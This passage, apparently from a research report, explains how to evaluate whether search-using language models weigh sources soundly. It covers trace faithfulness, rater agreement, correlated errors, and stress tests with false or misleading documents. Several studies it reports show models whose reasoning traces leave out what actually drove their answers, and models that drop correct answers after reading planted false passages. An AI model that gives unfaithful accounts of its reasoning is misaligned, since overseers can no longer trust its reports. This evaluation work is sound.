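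Another case shows a model's memory overriding its prompt. A user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B portrayed him as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 responses, but in only 3 of 30 when a fictional name replaced his. In 27 of 30 reasoning traces, the model wrote nothing about how it would portray him, so a reader could not have seen the name's influence in those traces.

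The test also needs edits that should make no difference. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts on posts from an online forum about personal disputes. A user had added an opinion to each post, which had changed the model's verdict in half the cases and made no difference in the other half.

| Model giving the explanation | Credited the opinion when it mattered | Credited the opinion when it did not |
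|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining another model's verdicts | 100% | 100% |

Only the larger Qwen model did noticeably better than chance at telling cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't. Opus and the smaller Qwen model could not tell them apart. If the researchers had tested only the cases where the opinion mattered, Opus would have looked perfect and the smaller Qwen model's training would have looked like a great success.

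Models may have no special insight into their own behaviour either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. These are small models, so the result may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Until someone tests those models, an evaluator should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis, like an informed observer's.

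Suppose a model answers that 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage and explains that it relied on Zhang's article because it was the most recent. The evaluator can change only the article's date, to one in 2024, and run each version 30 times. If the model answers 38 in 28 runs before the edit and 27 after it, the date probably did not decide the answer. This test requires the search results to include a credible page with a different total. If every other page also gave 38, the answer would stay the same even if the model had stopped relying on Zhang's article.

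### Agreeing on why an answer went wrong

People who read traces also have to agree on what they see. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined one kind of failure, in which a model notices a required detail of a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers from 12 models in 11 languages, and native speakers graded a sample of 179. Agreement is measured by kappa:

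*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Claude and the first group of readers agreed on the reason for failure in 50.7% of cases. Chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement, because Claude found the failure in 66.2% of the answers and the readers found it in 36.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) ÷ (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

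| Raters | Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First readers and Claude | Whether the answer was right | 0.93 |
| First readers and Claude | Whether the model noticed a detail and dropped it | 0.09 |
| First and second readers | Whether the model noticed a detail and dropped it | 0.66 |
| Second readers and Claude, with the readers' instructions | Whether the model noticed a detail and dropped it | 0.64 |

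The last two rows leave out cases that a rater called unclear. They show that people can agree reasonably well on a reason, and that Claude can agree with them when given the same definition and example. Its original instructions were broader. But both groups of readers saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading. These were maths problems, but search errors pose a similar difficulty, since the judges of the chatbots' news errors also disagreed.

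Forcing every failure into one category is also a problem, because half of the failures had evidence for more than one and the program assigned whichever it tested first. Changing the order of the tests moved the share of failures attributed to dropped details from 26.4% to 76.4%. Beesetty recommends reporting how often categories overlap, trying different orders, checking the labels against independent raters and investigating any systematic disagreement.

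Investigating one such disagreement exposed a faulty question. In English, a character's dogs each had "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. Claude often blamed models for dropping a detail they had never received. Someone coding search traces could make the same mistake by blaming a model for ignoring a page that had failed to load.

### A checklist for coding a trace

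With these limits in mind, two people can code a trace independently on five points:

| Item | Mark it if the model | What the mark can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source named | Identifies the page behind a claim | That it opened the page, or that the page affected the answer |
| Reason for trust given | Explains why one source deserves more weight | That this reason decided the choice, rather than fame or search rank |
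| Conflict noticed | Mentions a disagreement between pages, or between a page and its memory | That it resolved the disagreement soundly |
| Date checked | Compares the period a claim covers with the date in the question | That the page's date is accurate, or that the claim still holds |
| Revision explained | Cites evidence for changing an earlier answer | That the evidence caused the change, rather than pressure from the user |

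An unmarked item doesn't prove a failure either, because a model may check a date without writing that it did. Coders should work from shared definitions and examples, have an "unclear" option, and not know whether the answer was right. They should mark an item "not applicable" if it could not arise, for example because the model never changed its answer.

Suppose the model in the marriage example writes: "Zhang counts 38 in June 2026. Pew includes Nepal, but only under an interim order. The totals of 35 and 37 are older." The coders would mark the source, the conflict and the date. They might disagree about whether "older" is a reason for trusting Zhang, so the definition should settle that in advance. The last item does not apply because the model made no revision.

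The evaluator should report the five items separately, because a total would favour models that write more, and these don't necessarily disclose more. In Young's test, the model with the longest typical reasoning acknowledged relying on hints in 56.9% of cases, compared with 84.9% for the model with the second-shortest.

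## What agreement between final answers shows about the reasoning

An evaluator without a search log or reasoning trace can still compare a model's answers with and without search. If the answers match, the search may have confirmed what the model already knew, or the model may have ignored the search results.

### Why two answers may match

Suppose a model answers in June 2026 that 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage, first from memory and then with search. With search, it may have weighed the pages soundly and found that they supported the number it remembered. It may have looked only for confirmation, stopping at the first page that contained 38. Or it may have ignored the search results and written what it remembered.

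A model's memory and the web pages it finds can also contain the same error. After the Supreme Court of Nepal's ruling on 18 June, a model could give 38 from memory and find the same figure on pages that nobody had updated, so its two answers would match but both be wrong.

The first three explanations differ only in what the model would have done if the pages had supported another number, so two matching answers are not enough to tell them apart.

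### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between final answers is weak evidence of sound reasoning. This example uses invented percentages to compare how likely agreement is for a model that weighs evidence soundly and for one that relies on memory, either ignoring its search results or using them only to confirm a guess.

On easy questions, memory and the web are usually both right. Suppose sound weighing produces matching answers 95% of the time and memory-led answering 98%. Thirty agreements then favour the memory-led model by:

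*(0.98 ÷ 0.95)³⁰ ≈ 2.5 to 1*

An evaluator who started with even odds would now think it 72% likely that the model is memory-led.

Now add two questions on which good evidence contradicts the model's memory. Suppose a sound model switches to the evidence's answer 85% of the time and a memory-led one 10%. If the model switches both times, the results favour sound weighing by:

*(0.85 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 72 to 1*

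With the thirty agreements included, the odds are still about 28 to 1 in favour of sound weighing. It would take about 69 agreements to offset the evidence from one switch. A failure to switch would favour memory-led answering by 0.90 to 0.15, or 6 to 1.

The multiplication assumes that, for each kind of model, a switch on one question doesn't change the chance of a switch on the other. If both questions depended on the same website and the second result followed automatically from the first, the two switches together would be worth only 8.5 to 1.

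Other percentages would change the odds. If the 95% and 98% were swapped, thirty agreements would favour sound weighing by 2.5 to 1. But agreement on easy questions is weak evidence when both kinds of model nearly always agree on them. With switching rates of 60% and 30%, two switches would still favour sound weighing by 4 to 1.

### Search agents that may already know the answer

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, studies how much search agents rely on memory. Its first experiments use BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find without a long search.

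Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, the most of six models. Its accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be anywhere between 11% and 44.5%.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, this information came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page in more than half of the queries. In later rounds the share passed 60%. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used its evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

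The first of these findings doesn't show that the models already knew the answers, because such a query may only test a guess.

One experiment used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, labeled to show which documents support each answer. The researchers removed all the supporting documents but let the models search the rest. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

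| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with this search than with no search at all. The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their guesses and struggle when no page confirms those guesses. They call this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

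They then wrote 335 new questions that models could hardly answer from memory. Each depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below 2% without search. With search, their average accuracy over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. The same models had scored 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The individual drops ranged from 14 to 36 points, although the paper's summary gives a range of 25 to 40.

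Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The researchers therefore attribute the models' lower scores on the new ones to the loss of help from memory, not to harder questions. That is plausible, but questions equally hard for people may differ in difficulty for models. For instance, fewer pages may mention a recent fact, and a model's browsing tool may fail to open them.

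The researchers also point out that BrowseComp scores predicted models' ranking on the new questions less well (rank correlation 0.74) than their ranking on a Chinese version of BrowseComp (0.87). With only 11 models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why the blocked searches failed

The drop may instead be due to the documents left in the collection. They included "hard negatives", pages that look relevant but don't help answer the question. If those pages led the models to wrong answers, the problem would be too much trust in retrieved text, which is almost the opposite of depending on memory.

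Nobody wrote these pages to deceive a model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which describes the collection, explains that GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and that the researchers kept the pages Google returned, about 76 per question. A truthful page that matches one clue can still suggest the wrong person or film. *LiveBrowseComp* partly acknowledges this, stating that searching can pull a model away from a correct answer and towards such pages.

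*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested irrelevant and false documents separately. It replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for each query, and gave 12 systems questions from BrowseComp-Plus and from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. When every document was irrelevant, the share of wrong answers from Search-R1, a small open search agent, rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The GPT-5 mini and nano models more often declined to answer or used up their 100 searches. False documents misled some systems more than irrelevant ones did. DR-Tulu, another open agent, gave wrong answers 59.1% of the time with false documents and 33.8% with irrelevant ones.

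So a model can fail badly without reading anything false, and false documents don't always override what it learned in training. GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly even though every document was wrong about the relevant fact.

A third explanation is that *LiveBrowseComp* used different prompts with and without search. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that weakly remembers an answer might give it under the first prompt and withhold it under the second.

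Pagadala and colleagues found that unhelpful documents can have this effect even without such a difference in instructions. They gave four models on-topic text from the same collection that lacked the answer. Gemma 4 31B declined to answer 57.8% of the time, up from 8.5% without documents, and Qwen3.5-35B declined 41.8% of the time, up from 2.0%. The text made little difference to how often gpt-oss and Nemotron declined. The researchers used only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so declining was an improvement. The same caution would lower a model's score on questions it could have answered from memory.

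Other models keep answering when the evidence is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) took a Wikipedia collection and deleted the passage that settled each question. The small open models they tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 points more often than before. In a legal test, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that passages on the right topic led models to give answers that the passages didn't support.

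The blocked searches therefore show that search can lead models away from right answers, but not that dependence on memory was the cause. They also suggest that these models don't simply ignore their search results, because a model that did should have scored about the same in both columns, apart from the effect of the prompts.

An evaluator could separate the three explanations by using the same prompt throughout and running the blocked search twice, once with the hard negatives and once with no results at all. If scores fell only with the hard negatives, those pages caused the drop. If scores fell equally in both runs, the lack of confirmation was enough to cause it. If scores fell in neither, the original drop probably came from the prompts. The evaluator should also record whether each failure was a refusal, a wrong answer taken from a page, or a wrong answer the model produced itself,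 because the published scores count all three the same way.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two sets of answers can match often simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors. Both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they have the same outcome on 82%.

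The usual correction has the same form as kappa, the measure of agreement between graders in the previous section. If the two accuracies are *a* and *b*, then:

*agreement expected by chance = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*

In the earlier table of 200 questions, the model was right on 80% closed-book and 88% with search, and it was either right both times or wrong both times on 82%. Chance would produce 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12, or 72.8%. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.82 − 0.728) ÷ 0.272, or 0.34, only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

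This formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count them as disagreement and calculate the chance level as if each wrong option were equally likely. Suppose the 200 questions have four options each, and the model repeated its wrong answer on only 6 of the 14 questions it got wrong both times. Observed agreement then falls to 78%, expected agreement to 71.2%, and the corrected figure to 0.24.

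However, wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen. If most people believe a myth, two models may repeat it without having anything else in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore set the chance level separately for each question. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question match. A shared error counts for little if nearly every model that fails gives the same wrong answer, and for much more if their wrong answers vary. Even against this stricter baseline, pairs of models shared more errors on average than chance would predict.

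An evaluator can use the same method to compare one model's answers with and without search. But high agreement, even after correcting for chance, doesn't show why the answers match. The same memory influences both answers, and some questions are harder than others in both conditions. Both raise agreement above chance, whether the model weighs its evidence or ignores it.

### Shared and repeated errors

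Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a less independent check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others, while the random baseline treats them all as equally likely.

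Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may have changed, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect the errors of today's leading models to be more independent.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share errors. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions, instead of the 4% expected by chance, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right about 91% of the time.

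A model's memory and its search results can share errors, because the model may have been trained on the same pages that the search returns. Agreement between the two is least reassuring for the common mistakes that a user would most want search to correct.

Repeating the question doesn't remove such errors, and a reasoning mode can make them more consistent. In September 2026, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their own reasoning mode switched on and off, so that nothing else about the model differed. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers chosen at random would be the same:

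*sum of n(n − 1) over the different wrong answers ÷ N(N − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of times the model gave a particular wrong answer and *N* is its total number of wrong answers. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them are the same, the result is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6.

On the mathematics set MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose in all ten pairings of a model with a benchmark. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that had produced at least two errors in each mode. The probability rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

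The evidence comes from two fairly small models without search, and the ten comparisons are not fully independent. It still suggests that evaluators should be careful about how they interpret agreement between repeated runs of a reasoning model. If the model gives the same answer in five closed-book runs and five search runs, all ten answers may come from one persistent mistake.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. When a reasoning model's answers agree, they may therefore be more likely to be right, even though its errors are harder to detect by repeating the question.

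### When the two answers differ

A changed answer is more informative than a matching one, but it can be a failure as well as a success. Compare the two kinds of model from the likelihood example with a third, which follows any page it reads:

| Question | Sound weighing | Memory-led | Follows any page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory right, evidence good | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Memory wrong, evidence good | Changes | Same answer | Changes |
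| Memory right, evidence misleading | Same answer | Same answer | Changes |

The first row doesn't distinguish between any of the three models. The second distinguishes the memory-led model from the other two, and the third distinguishes the model that follows any page. An evaluator needs to test both kinds of conflict and repeat the runs to account for random changes in the answers.

The two switches in the likelihood example fit the third model, which follows any page, slightly better than the sound one. If the third model switches 98% of the time and the sound one 85%, two switches favour the third by (0.98 ÷ 0.85)², or 1.3 to 1. The evaluator could add two questions where a misleading page contradicts a correct memory. If a sound model keeps its answer to such questions 80% of the time and the third model only 10%, keeping both answers favours sound weighing by 64 to 1. These percentages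 are also invented.

Real models can correct their own errors when given good evidence. Pagadala and colleagues put each model's own wrong answer into the conversation, stated confidently, and then supplied passages that included the right answer. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss gave the right answer in 93% to 95% of cases and repeated their earlier mistake in no more than 3%. Nemotron was right in only 57% and repeated its mistake in 27.5%. When the first three models changed their answer after reading the passages, the new answer was nearly always right.

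In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents and gave it a passage in which they had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. One prompt allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge if it conflicted with the passage. The other instructed it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage.

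| Model | Own knowledge allowed | Documents come first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 16% |
| Average of four open search agents | 38% | 48% |

The second column partly measures how well models follow instructions, but the first shows that one false passage can make a model abandon a correct answer even when it is free to reject the passage. The open agents did much worse than the commercial models. The two groups differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show that training a model to search makes it more likely to accept false passages.

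In two 8-billion-parameter models that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the instruction to put documents first increased the share of right answers that the models abandoned after reading a false passage. The increase was 14.0 percentage points in one model and 9.7 in the other. The instruction did not clearly increase the share of wrong answers that the models corrected after reading an accurate passage. An instruction can therefore make a model change its answers more often without making it better at deciding when to change them.

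### The case for judging by outcomes

Agreement is still useful evidence that an answer is stable. Products don't always search when they should, as ChatGPT's answers about Maduro's capture suggested, so it matters to users whether searching changes the answer. Disagreement is also an easy way to find questions that a person should check, because nobody has to know the right answer first.

Agreement among repeated answers also gives some information about accuracy. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, choosing the most common of eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between a single answer's accuracy and a perfect score. This held for models with and without reasoning.

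Ignoring search can also be the right decision. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that responses were better on every measure of quality when models chose not to search than when they did. The paper concludes that models are good at judging when memory is enough. The prompts answered without search were probably easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that searching would not have helped. Still, relying on memory is reasonable for stable, well-known facts.

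A broader objection is that users want right answers and have little reason to care how a model reaches them. A doctor checking a drug dose or a journalist checking a date gains nothing from a sound method that gives the wrong answer. On this view, a model should be judged only by whether it answers correctly across a wide range of questions.

If a test covers a wide enough range of questions, high accuracy on every type is good evidence that the model weighs sources soundly, even if the evaluator never reads a trace or edits a page. Suppose the test includes changed facts, copied falsehoods, misleading top results and true claims that sound false. A model that relies on memory alone will fail on the changed facts, and one that copies the top result will fail when that result is wrong. A model that contradicts users out of habit will fail on the true claims that sound false.

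Much of the disagreement over whether to evaluate models by their outcomes or their methods is about which questions a test contains. The counterfactual tests in earlier sections also evaluate a model by its answers, but they use evidence that will lead an unsound method to a wrong answer.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when other methods could also have produced it. GPT-5 mini's 60% score on HotpotQA with false documents may show that the model resisted bad evidence, but Rousseau and colleagues caution that it may also reflect contamination, because the model could have seen the questions in training. The same model answered almost none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly under those conditions. How well it would serve users therefore depends on which benchmark their questions resemble.

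Even a varied test covers only the kinds of conflict its author thought to include. Until the Nepal ruling, the marriage question could not separate a model that remembered the answer 38 from one that weighed the pages, and afterward only an evaluator who knew about the ruling could have marked the answers correctly.
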